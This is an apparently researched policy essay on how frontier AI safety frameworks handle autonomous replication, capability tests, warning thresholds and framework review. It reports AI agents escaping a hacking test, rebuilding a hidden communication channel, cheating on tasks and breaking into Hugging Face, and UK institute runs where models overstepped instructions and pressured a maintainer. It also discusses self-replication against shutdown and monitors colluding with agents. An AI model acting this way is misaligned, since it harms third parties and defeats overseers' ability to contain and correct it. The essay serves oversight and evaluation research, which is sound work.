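Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had the clearest threshold. A model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on hardware it rented. Google DeepMind reasoned that such a model could cause harm in many ways and scale up its activity without running short of resources, and that it would be especially hard to constrain if well-equipped criminals supported it. Version 3.1 has no autonomy domain. Its closest equivalent is the level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to evade oversight but not its ability to pay for its own servers.

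Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction. The first version made autonomous replication a trigger for the company's third level of safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version turned it into a checkpoint that no longer triggered them, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for that level.

OpenAI keeps autonomous replication as a Research Category. To qualify, a model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". On a strict reading, almost nothing could meet this definition. Breaking into servers for computing power, spreading ransomware and designing a pathogen all use tracked capabilities. The copies would have to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars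 in losses, through crimes such as fraud, blackmail or hiring people to do violence. If each copy stole $50,000 a year, it would take four million copies to steal $200 billion in a year.

Mowshowitz also read the definition as excluding replication that relies on tracked abilities, but he reports that he has since received assurances that OpenAI didn't mean this. On the looser reading, a model that hacks its way onto new machines can meet the definition, as long as the severe harm comes from something other than a tracked ability. This still excludes the most worrying case, where a population of copies that nobody can switch off uses its hacking ability to attack a power grid.

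OpenAI probably included the phrase to avoid counting the same harm under two categories. That aim is sensible, but an assessor can prevent double counting later, when adding up the risks. If the exclusion is part of the capability's definition, testers may never examine the combination.

OpenAI's compliance framework doesn't have this exclusion, but it lists the ability to "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures" only in its top loss-of-control tier, alongside outperforming the world's leading experts. That placement seems too high, because the tests by Air and colleagues suggest that large parts of replication don't require exceptional ability. A model could therefore become competent enough to fund itself and cause problems while still well below that tier.

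### AI research as a proxy

Karnofsky defines his autonomy domain as the ways in which models could create or accumulate significant resources without people in the loop. Its only tripwire is for automated AI research, even though the definition sounds like resource acquisition. He presumably left out a tripwire for resource acquisition because he drops candidates that another tripwire would give early warning of.

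He expects AI research to come first for several reasons. Developers are especially likely to train their models for it, because it speeds up their own work. Its experiments give quick feedback, and it needs little physical presence. He also thinks that ability at AI research would indicate general skill at solving problems, coordinating and recovering from surprises, which a rogue model would need for any large project. He explicitly applies the early-warning argument to research in other fields, such as robotics. The way he arranges his list suggests that the argument also covers earning money and sustaining copies, though he doesn't say so.

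The inference looks doubtful. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models that sell, negotiate, buy supplies and handle payments. Sales also give quick feedback, often within hours, and online commerce needs no more physical presence than programming does. Three of his reasons for expecting AI research to come early therefore apply almost equally well to commerce.

His tripwire also requires far more skill than many scams or freelance jobs do. A model reaches it by doing all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. A model that has never had a useful research idea might still run a profitable online business and move itself to a new server when a hosting provider closes its account. It could then sustain a population of copies without triggering the tripwire.

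There is already some evidence that models can copy themselves before they can automate AI research. Two of the open models that copied themselves in the tests by Air and colleagues were small enough to run on a single processor, and they clearly could not replace a leading research team. Even Anthropic's best models did none of the company's research fully autonomously in August. A proxy based on AI research would therefore have given no warning that models could copy themselves.

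Karnofsky could reply that copying onto a defenceless server isn't catastrophic, and that a population able to survive a determined international effort to remove it would need the same problem-solving skills that automated research requires. This is a reasonable argument about the most extreme version of the threat, and it is supported a little by how most benchmark scores rise together. The argument is much weaker for a criminal group that releases thousands of copies to commit fraud and restarts them whenever somebody shuts them down. An assessor who uses the proxy should at least run a cheap commercial test alongside it, and drop the proxy if the results diverge.

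### Whether replication is dangerous by itself

OpenAI demoted the category because the threat models weren't mature enough, and the vagueness of step 6 supports that reason. A million copies that design websites and pay for their own hosting would be strange and unwelcome, but they wouldn't kill anyone. To cause severe harm, they would also need a harmful capability, and if that is hacking or biology, another category already covers it.

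Mowshowitz thinks replication is worrying enough without a specific accompanying risk. He would return to the 2023 definition and rate a model Critical if it could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, and High if it could do so only when a person spelled out the methods. These thresholds are rough, but testers could start working with them immediately, which they probably couldn't do with OpenAI's definition.

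The strongest argument on his side is that replication can prevent developers from responding to other dangers after people discover them. Every framework relies on the developer being able to add a filter, suspend an account or withdraw a model. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each month of contributing to a catastrophe. If the developer notices and withdraws it after one month, the total risk is 0.1%. If self-sustaining copies keep running for five years at the same monthly risk, the total is about 5.8%. Replication raises the risk in this example because the developer can no longer withdraw the model, not because it adds a new way of causing harm. OpenAI's own "irremediable" criterion is meant for very similar cases.

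The argument is weaker for open models, because nobody can withdraw published weights anyway. Replication would still make the copies independent of people, so they would keep working after their original user lost interest, ran out of money or went to prison. This would increase risk, but by less than it would for a closed model.

Replication is mostly dangerous in combination with other capabilities, so the category should include those combinations. Replication should have its own entry, with a threshold based on whether a model, using all its abilities, can keep a growing number of copies running against ordinary defences. Testers could check this in a closed network with simulated customers, banks and security staff. Tests of copying are already good enough to contribute to this threshold, but tests of earning money and persistence aren't, so the threshold should be provisional. When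 a model reaches it, developers should tighten the security of the weights and judge every other category on the assumption that they may be unable to withdraw the model later.

Cloud companies and operators of servers with powerful processors would have to do much of the remaining work, through identity checks and faster detection. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. A developer whose closed model reached the threshold should warn these companies immediately, because they might face an open model with the same ability within a year.

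## Choosing what to measure for each category

A developer that tested only whether a model can copy itself would learn little about autonomous replication, because the uncertain parts of that route are earning money and surviving shutdown. Other categories have the same problem. Developers tend to test what is easy to score, and the easy part of a threat model is rarely the part that stops an attacker. It is better to start from the threat model and work towards the test:

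1. Name the step that the actor would find hardest without the model.
2. Describe the most demanding test of that step that anyone could run.
3. Find cheaper tests that a dangerous model would have to pass.
4. Set a warning level far enough below the threshold to leave time to react.

### The hardest step and the hardest test

The hardest step depends on the actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a harm as feasible once an actor has enough money, skills and equipment. A model matters if it supplies what the actor lacks. For the five criminals in the electricity example, testers should measure whether the model can find the unknown flaw for them. For a government hacking unit, they should measure how many more flaws an expert team finds each month with the model's help.

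The test in the second step is Karnofsky's limit evaluation, which someone should be able to run within about a year and use for key decisions. For hacking, he suggests asking professionals like those in a mid-level state programme to use the model to attack organisations that have consented. They would try to match what top intelligence services have achieved, without taking sensitive data, and report how they got in. For finding software flaws, where a model might far exceed any human, he would give vulnerability researchers early access and see whether they find flaws much faster.

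A model that passes a limit evaluation may still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled test is easier than the real world. But no practical way to check remains at that point, so Karnofsky would have the developer assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Describing the test in advance also makes a vague threshold like "meaningful assistance" more precise by specifying who gets the assistance, how long they have and what counts as success.

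Some of these tests are dangerous to run. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal hacking evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS concludes that safe tests can't reproduce real conditions perfectly, and shouldn't try to. Developers should therefore report what they left out of a test to keep it safe, since a model's failure is less reassuring if the missing part would have made its task easier.

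### Cheaper tests and warning levels

No developer can run a months-long experiment on every new version of a model. Karnofsky proposes using quicker tasks that a model would have to manage to pass the limit evaluation. A model that fails one of these tasks would very probably fail the limit evaluation too, but passing shows only that it can do that task.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for companies whose models lag behind the leaders. Its second requirement is that the model must be robustly unable to do the task, even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with the full weights might make, such as training it to attempt harmful tasks or running several copies together.

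METR's template has companies publish two kinds of score for their dangerous capabilities. One is an early warning threshold, below which the company is confident that a model lacks the capability. The other is its best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. METR leaves the numbers to each company, but the distance between the two should depend on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to prepare. A simple formula is:

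warning level = dangerous score − monthly gain × (months between tests + months to prepare safeguards) − margin for error

Suppose a dangerous model would score 80% on some test. Scores rise by 3 points a month, the company tests every three months, safeguards take six months to prepare, and the margin for error is 5 points. The warning level is then 80 − 3 × (3 + 6) − 5, or 48%. If scores rise twice as fast, the warning level falls to 21%, and many harmless models will trigger it. Testing monthly would raise it only to 33%. Cutting the preparation time from six months to two, while still testing every three months, would raise it to 45%. In this example, preparing safeguards early helps more than testing frequently.

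OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI's "deep dives" cost more and include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. After reading the results of the scalable evaluations, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that the model has reached High or Critical capability, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive.

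OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all dangerous models, and high precision, meaning that most of their alarms are real. A scalable test of a prerequisite skill can have excellent recall, but its precision is poor once many harmless models can pass it. Deep dives help identify which alarms are real, but the group may skip them when every score is below its indicative threshold. OpenAI also uses periodic deep dives to check the scalable tests, but between those checks, a dangerous model could get through if it could cause harm without the skill that the test measured.

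Google's alert thresholds do much the same job as METR's early warnings, and Google can likewise move them when progress speeds up.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes a series of warnings in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025). Each warning is a precursory capability, meaning a smaller skill that the dangerous one requires. Apollo arranges these skills in a "zoning taxonomy" that runs from basic abilities up to a "red line" of unacceptable risk. For the attack on the electricity companies, the series might be reading unfamiliar code, recognising known flaws, finding new ones in practice software, and exploiting them in realistic systems. Apollo wants developers to tell government institutes as soon as they identify one of these skills in a model, before release, and the institutes to alert each other.

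A series of precursors shows governments how quickly the danger is approaching, and it could give different developers the same warning signs. But this works only if each skill is indispensable. A model that can't write a working exploit may find one online, or its user may write that part. A skill that is indispensable for a novice's attack may be unnecessary for an expert's, so each series should cover one threat model and one kind of actor.

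### The procedure applied to biological weapons

In the threat model behind OpenAI's High threshold, a novice uses a model as an expert adviser. The hardest step for the novice is probably the practical laboratory work, because much of the knowledge it requires is tacit and usually learned by watching and practising. For an expert trying to create something new, design may be harder than technique. CSIS reports that in August 2026 researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 that worked. This result matters for the expert threat model, but it is weak evidence about novices because it required trained scientists and extensive laboratory screening.

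A limit evaluation for novices would compare two groups of capable people without deep expertise, one with access to the model and one without. Karnofsky suggests giving them harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the real work, for example working with a microbe that doesn't spread between people.

He also suggests having human experts advise novices remotely, as a model would. This could test the threat model before any dangerous AI exists. If good advisers can't help novices complete the work through messages and pictures, a model that is only as good as they are probably can't either.

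The cheaper tests include multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, troubleshooting exercises, and written plans that specialists mark. METR's reference scores for one such test, ProtocolQA, are 79% for human experts, 73% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57% for the older GPT-4o. The warning level should be well below the expert score, partly because the developer needs the warning before it can start a laboratory trial, which takes months to organise.

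### What happened in the laboratory

By mid-2025 the written tests could no longer rule much out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, a hypothetical 10% success rate in the internet-only group would correspond to about 34% in the group with the model, not 47%.

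*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested practical work, and is the nearest public equivalent to a limit evaluation for novices. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

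The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them laboratory technique, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
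|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. More of the people with models reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and an analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped.

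Several findings help explain why strong written performance led to so little practical success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show technique that text only describes. On one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice would struggle to notice such errors. Two-fifths of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture. People who used the models more were not detectably better at cell culture.

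The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their 95% confidence interval is compatible with models raising completion of the core sequence from 6.6% to about 17%, which would be worrying if the task were building a real weapon.

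The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to acquire controlled materials, and did simplified tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But the trial may have understated how dangerous the models are. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, whereas a determined group could practise for months or build better tools. The models are also more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

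The written tests worked as prerequisites, since models that pass them might be dangerous and need further testing. They misled only people who took a pass as proof that novices could now do the work. Expert judgement did no better, as a group of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, overestimating both the novices' ability and the help they would get.

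A trial like this is also too slow to guide a decision about whether to release a particular model. The sessions ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Such trials are probably most useful for calibrating cheaper tests, by showing which written or visual exercises predict success in the lab. Future trials should record progress at each step, as this one did, because the final completion rate provides very little information when only nine of 153 people finish.

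### How much public benchmarks cover

The EU Code names capabilities and propensities for companies to consider. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how many of them are tested by common public benchmarks. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with whichever of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities it tested. They chose that model from three candidates because it agreed most closely with human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

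Prandi and colleagues found no questions on three capabilities: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. They found 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and 31 on offensive hacking. Most of the rest were about false statements, unreliable performance and social bias.

The zeros partly reflect which benchmarks the researchers chose. They left out coding benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, although coding is central to both AI research and hacking. The six they kept mostly test knowledge, reasoning, bias and truthfulness, so they were unlikely to include a test of self-replication. Better public tests already existed. Karnofsky had named three benchmarks for AI research tasks in December 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes two models' results on the UK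 AI Security Institute's replication tasks.

Large question counts can also be misleading. The researchers classified 88% of all the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation because they counted false statements and bias as components of that risk, but only 642 questions tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. An assessor learns far less about manipulation from a multiple-choice question about a common misconception than from an experiment on whether a model can change people's minds.

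Coverage has improved somewhat since then. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (September 2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks, including loss of control, and tested 18 models on 1,188 items from them. They describe the coverage as uneven and say that some harms may be weakly represented or missing.

Their index doesn't close the gap for AI research because it mainly measures propensity, such as whether a model goes along with a harmful request, and brings in capability through a separate general score. A model that refused every request could score well on propensity and still be able to automate a whole laboratory. The index is more useful for judging safeguards. When Emmerson and colleagues presented the same request in several ways and counted only the worst response, scores fell by 14 to 37 points.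 An attacker can keep rephrasing a request, so the worst response is a better guide to misuse than the average.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that, besides running public benchmarks, companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo. Some of this secrecy is justified, because published questions can end up in training data and detailed weapons tests could help someone trying to build a weapon. But it means outsiders can't tell whether the private tests cover what the public ones miss. Developers could solve much of this problem by publishing which step of which threat model each private test covers, without revealing the questions.

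### How outside evaluators choose their domains

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so its priorities reflect the government's, and it doesn't have to follow AI companies' lists of capability categories. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes like fraud. The institute built a large set of replication tests while developers were demoting replication in their frameworks, so assessors still have evidence on a danger that few companies have a threshold for.

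The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a narrower brief. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Like OpenAI's measurability criterion, this wording favours risks that people already know how to measure, and it probably gives loss of control a lower priority. CSIS recommends that CAISI work with several government departments and the national laboratories on separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states. This would help most with nuclear weapons, because those laboratories can legally work with classified knowledge that companies lack.

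METR is a nonprofit, so it can choose its own subjects. Its template lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberoffence and automated AI research, and leaves space for companies to add more. METR's own experiments have mostly concerned autonomy and AI research. This is probably partly because software tasks are fairly cheap to run and easy to score, and don't need a laboratory or a security clearance.

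What outside evaluators test therefore depends as much on their mandates, expertise and access as on the size of each threat, so a lack of independent tests in an area is poor evidence that the area is safe. Agreement between evaluators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they learn from each other. METR's template refers readers to Karnofsky's sketch for example thresholds, which he developed after discussions with people from METR, the British and American institutes, and the three leading developers.

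### When models outgrow a test

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives models tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to their success rates, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. This works only if the set includes enough tasks that are too long for the model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours". Two models with true horizons of 20 and 100 hours might get similar results on these tasks.

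Suppose a developer had set its warning level for automated AI research at a 40-hour horizon, which current tests cannot reliably measure. No reliable measurement could trigger the warning, even though the threat would be unchanged. A careless reader of the safety report might be reassured that no model had measurably reached 40 hours. Developers should publish the highest level that each test can measure and never set a warning above it.

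Biology tests have the same problem. CSIS reports that, according to the UK institute, frontier models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests by 2025. Those tests can still show that a weak model lacks the relevant knowledge, but they can no longer show this for frontier models, which matter most.

Longer or harder tasks are the obvious replacement, but they are expensive. To measure how long people take on twenty 100-hour tasks, with three people attempting each, an evaluator would have to pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work. The new tasks might not stay useful for long either, because a model with a 16-hour time horizon would pass 100 hours in less than a year if the horizon doubled every four months. Evidence from real work, such as METR's investigation inside Anthropic, has no such ceiling, but it requires the company's cooperation and usually arrives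 late.

If neither is available, the developer has to decide what to assume. Under METR's template, a company that can't produce reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability must put the safeguards in place, and stop development and deployment as needed until they are in place. This is the right default for severe harms, and developers should commit to it before a test becomes too easy to be informative. For example, a company could start work on a replacement test when its best model passes half of the hardest tasks, and treat the threshold as crossed if the replacement isn't ready by the time a model passes nearly all of them.

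## Checking and revising the list

A list of capability categories can go out of date, as a test can. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, the current version was sixteen months old. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considers the 2023 original obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's models had already broken into another company before the announcement. A good review process would find such gaps earlier.

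### What should start a review

A scheduled review is useful for catching slow changes that nobody notices day to day, such as a steady fall in the price of laboratory equipment. But capabilities can change a lot between reviews. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews.

Developers therefore also need to specify events that trigger an early review, such as an unexpected ability in a test, an incident at the company or a rival, or a failed safeguard. A trigger works best when it leaves little to judgement. For example, an engineer can report on the same day that an agent has reached a system outside its test environment, but busy staff can put off deciding that the framework is no longer adequate.

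In open-ended testing, testers get a model, tools and time but no category to test, and they report whatever worries them. Their findings improve the list only if the people who write the threat models then ask whether each finding reveals a new route to harm.

Outside reviewers can check the threat models as well as the test results. A laboratory that checks only the test results might confirm all of a developer's biology scores and never ask why the list omits persuasion.

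### What the developers have promised

Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. The review can change the risk domains as well as the thresholds. Between reviews, Google keeps looking for other domains and tries to learn from incidents. But Google itself decides whether there are grounds for an early review, and it says only that it "may" update the list afterwards.

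Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI admitted in its 2023 framework that its risk categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and had a dedicated workstream for adding new ones. They found no such process in the 2025 version. Its Research Categories help only with dangers that somebody has already named, and an internal group approves its threat models.

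Anthropic's May 2025 policy tied repeat testing to fixed intervals and to increases in training compute. For models that needed comprehensive testing, Anthropic also had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. It replaced that policy in February 2026, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and published a long explanation. Anthropic now records threshold changes in its risk reports, and METR has publicly criticised the automated research sections of two of them. Anthropic's reasoning about automated research has had more outside scrutiny than Google's framework requires for any category.

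### Scores for finding unknown risks

Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets a score on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher initially scored most criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

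The median overall score was 18%. A company that combined the best practice from each of the twelve frameworks would score 54%. The table shows the criteria that matter most for maintaining a list.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main known risks | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Justifies what it leaves out | 25% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
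| Looks for unknown risks before release | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Monitors for novel risks after release | 5% | 10% | 10% | 63% |
| Has outsiders validate its risk models | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 34% |

Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on looking for unknown risks before release. Google's zero is a little harsh, because it promises to keep looking for other domains. But Stelling and colleagues wanted a dedicated process, with details of the staff, time and expertise behind it, and no developer described one. No developer scored above 10% for feeding the results of open-ended testing back into its risk models.

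By contrast, Anthropic's score of 50% for outside validation looks generous. The company said only that it expected its security audits to include independent validation of threat modelling, and those audits wouldn't cover its threat models for biological weapons or automated research.

These scores are for documents, so a company that does excellent open-ended testing gets no credit unless its framework commits to it. The criteria also give credit for having a process, whatever its quality, so a company can score well for one that works badly. Google and Anthropic have since replaced the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. None of this casts much doubt on the main result, since strict marking alone can't easily explain nine zeros.

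### Auditing the list against the Hugging Face intrusion

Incidents let a reviewer check the list against real events as well as scenarios. Very few incidents cause severe harm, so the reviewer mostly has to use near misses. For each incident, the reviewer should ask which category would have given warning and which capabilities combined to produce it. The failure may lie in the list, the thresholds, the model's propensities or the containment.

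In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The list did include the most relevant category, cybersecurity. But the intrusion happened during the hacking test that should have given the warning. Developers therefore need to contain a model based on what a test might reveal rather than what earlier tests have shown.

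OpenAI had failed to do this. Constantin quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A list of capability categories would not have corrected that estimate.

The thresholds were probably also part of the problem. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable released model at the time, as High, and Astra took no part in the intrusion, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If the escaped model was also below Critical, the framework required little protection when the intrusion happened. A model needs much less ability than the Critical level describes to break out of a test and into one company.

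There had been a warning weeks before the attack. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the intrusion.

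A rule requiring a review after any unsanctioned exploit might have led OpenAI to reconsider its threat models at that point. But such warnings look clearer in hindsight, and a fair audit would also count similar episodes that led to nothing serious. If there were hundreds, the rule would need a narrower trigger.

Better monitoring would probably have helped more than another category. OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it built the system. A new incident in September is better evidence. The system flagged within 15 minutes that a model had reached the live internet,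 and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The models included Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. One action was pressuring a software maintainer, someone who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept.

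Ten of the 122 runs, about 8%, included an unsanctioned action, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. At 8% a run, a developer that ran ten similar tasks would have a 57% chance of at least one unsanctioned action. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower or higher, because it depends on the task and on how easy it is to overstep.

The institute would have learned from the cybersecurity category that these models could carry out attacks, but not that they would do so unasked. The main failure therefore concerned the models' propensities. Most frameworks have no threshold for how often a model exceeds its instructions, so even an alarming rate wouldn't automatically require a response.

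The maintainer case was also partly a failure of the list. Pressuring a person combines technical ability with persuasion, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for persuasion. A cyber team that tested only technical skills would miss this route, which closely resembles the phone call in the electricity example.

Containment failed if an action reached a real system or person. The finding about propensity matters whether or not containment failed, although a model that recognised a simulation might have behaved differently outside it.

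### Coordination among many agents

The Hugging Face intrusion suggests a candidate category, the ability of many agents to share information, divide up work and pursue a goal together. None of the seven lists compared at the start includes this as a separate entry. It is different from simply running many copies.

Suppose an attack has four steps, and an agent working alone has a 10% chance of solving each one. It completes all four with a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If fifty agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5%. If they share every solution, each step needs only one of the fifty to solve it:

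chance of success = (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)⁴ ≈ 98%

The formula assumes that the agents' failures are independent. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a developer that tested only single agents could badly underestimate what a group can do.

Coordination fits OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category fairly well. The route is plausible because agents have already used it. It is also new, since no comparable group of AI agents existed in 2021. Its severity is less clear because coordination doesn't hurt anyone by itself, though several hundred agents could attack many grid operators in the same week. Whether the harm would be immediate or irremediable depends on the other capability involved.

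Developers can partly measure what groups of agents can do. In its research environment, OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests the containment well, but it doesn't measure how much more a group can achieve than a single agent.

For now, coordination should therefore be a condition in tests of other capabilities, without a threshold of its own. The hacking and automated research teams should be the first to test groups of agents, because much of their work divides easily among them. Groups would probably add less in biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work. One team should also study unsanctioned coordination as a research entry, since no category's team would otherwise be responsible for it. That study should include the models that monitor other models, because a monitor that cooperated with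 the agents it was watching would defeat the safeguard.

### What has followed OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused any internal work with the model if that work didn't meet stricter security controls. It announced the rewrite eleven days later. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were.

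Since then, OpenAI has changed its practices faster than its list. By 18 November it was training frontier models without live internet access, but the new framework had apparently not appeared. eWeek reports that if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process that caused it. These measures address containment, the most obvious failure in July.

On 29 October, OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version is organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it. The update concerns propensity, meaning how models tend to behave, and doesn't add a capability category or move a threshold.

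A further proposal, from OpenAI, could matter more for the list. Leading developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of general capability thresholds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI suggests that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is the nearest thing to an IQ score for models and should be combined with other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough.

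General thresholds could trigger safeguards against a danger that nobody had listed. OpenAI would also have had to show that monitoring works for the model that escaped in July, if it had placed that model above the first threshold. But perplexity is a poor measure of the danger from cooperating copies of a model, because 700 copies have the same perplexity as one. It also gives little guidance about which safeguards a model needs, so OpenAI would still need specific categories for biology and hacking.

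### Starting from the whole system

A reviewer can also begin with the organisation that runs a model and ask how its controls could fail. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) did this for an imaginary frontier developer whose staff use an AI coding agent. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human code review and limits on the agent's access, then asked whether people could still lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

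They chose not to use fault trees, which trace an accident to the failure of particular parts. Harm can also come from parts that all work as designed but fit together badly, and control can slip away gradually without any obvious triggering event. They used three other methods:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treats published policies as a design for a control system, and looks for missing decision-makers, responsibilities and feedback.
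- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a control could become unsafe, for example because somebody applies it too late.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variation in daily work, such as a reviewer in a hurry, can gradually weaken safeguards.

The analysis of published policies found about 50 gaps. The public documents made nobody in particular responsible for four important tasks, including incident reporting and deciding whether to pause or restrict a model. They named the controls that enforce access rules but not who writes or updates those rules. They also gave someone the authority to expand a deployment temporarily before an audit, but gave nobody the matching authority to shrink one.

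A capability list would not reveal these gaps, because they would exist regardless of the model's scores. The method also draws attention to timing. An alert after 30 minutes would have been early enough in July, when the breach came more than a day later, but it would be useless against an agent that could do the damage in ten minutes.

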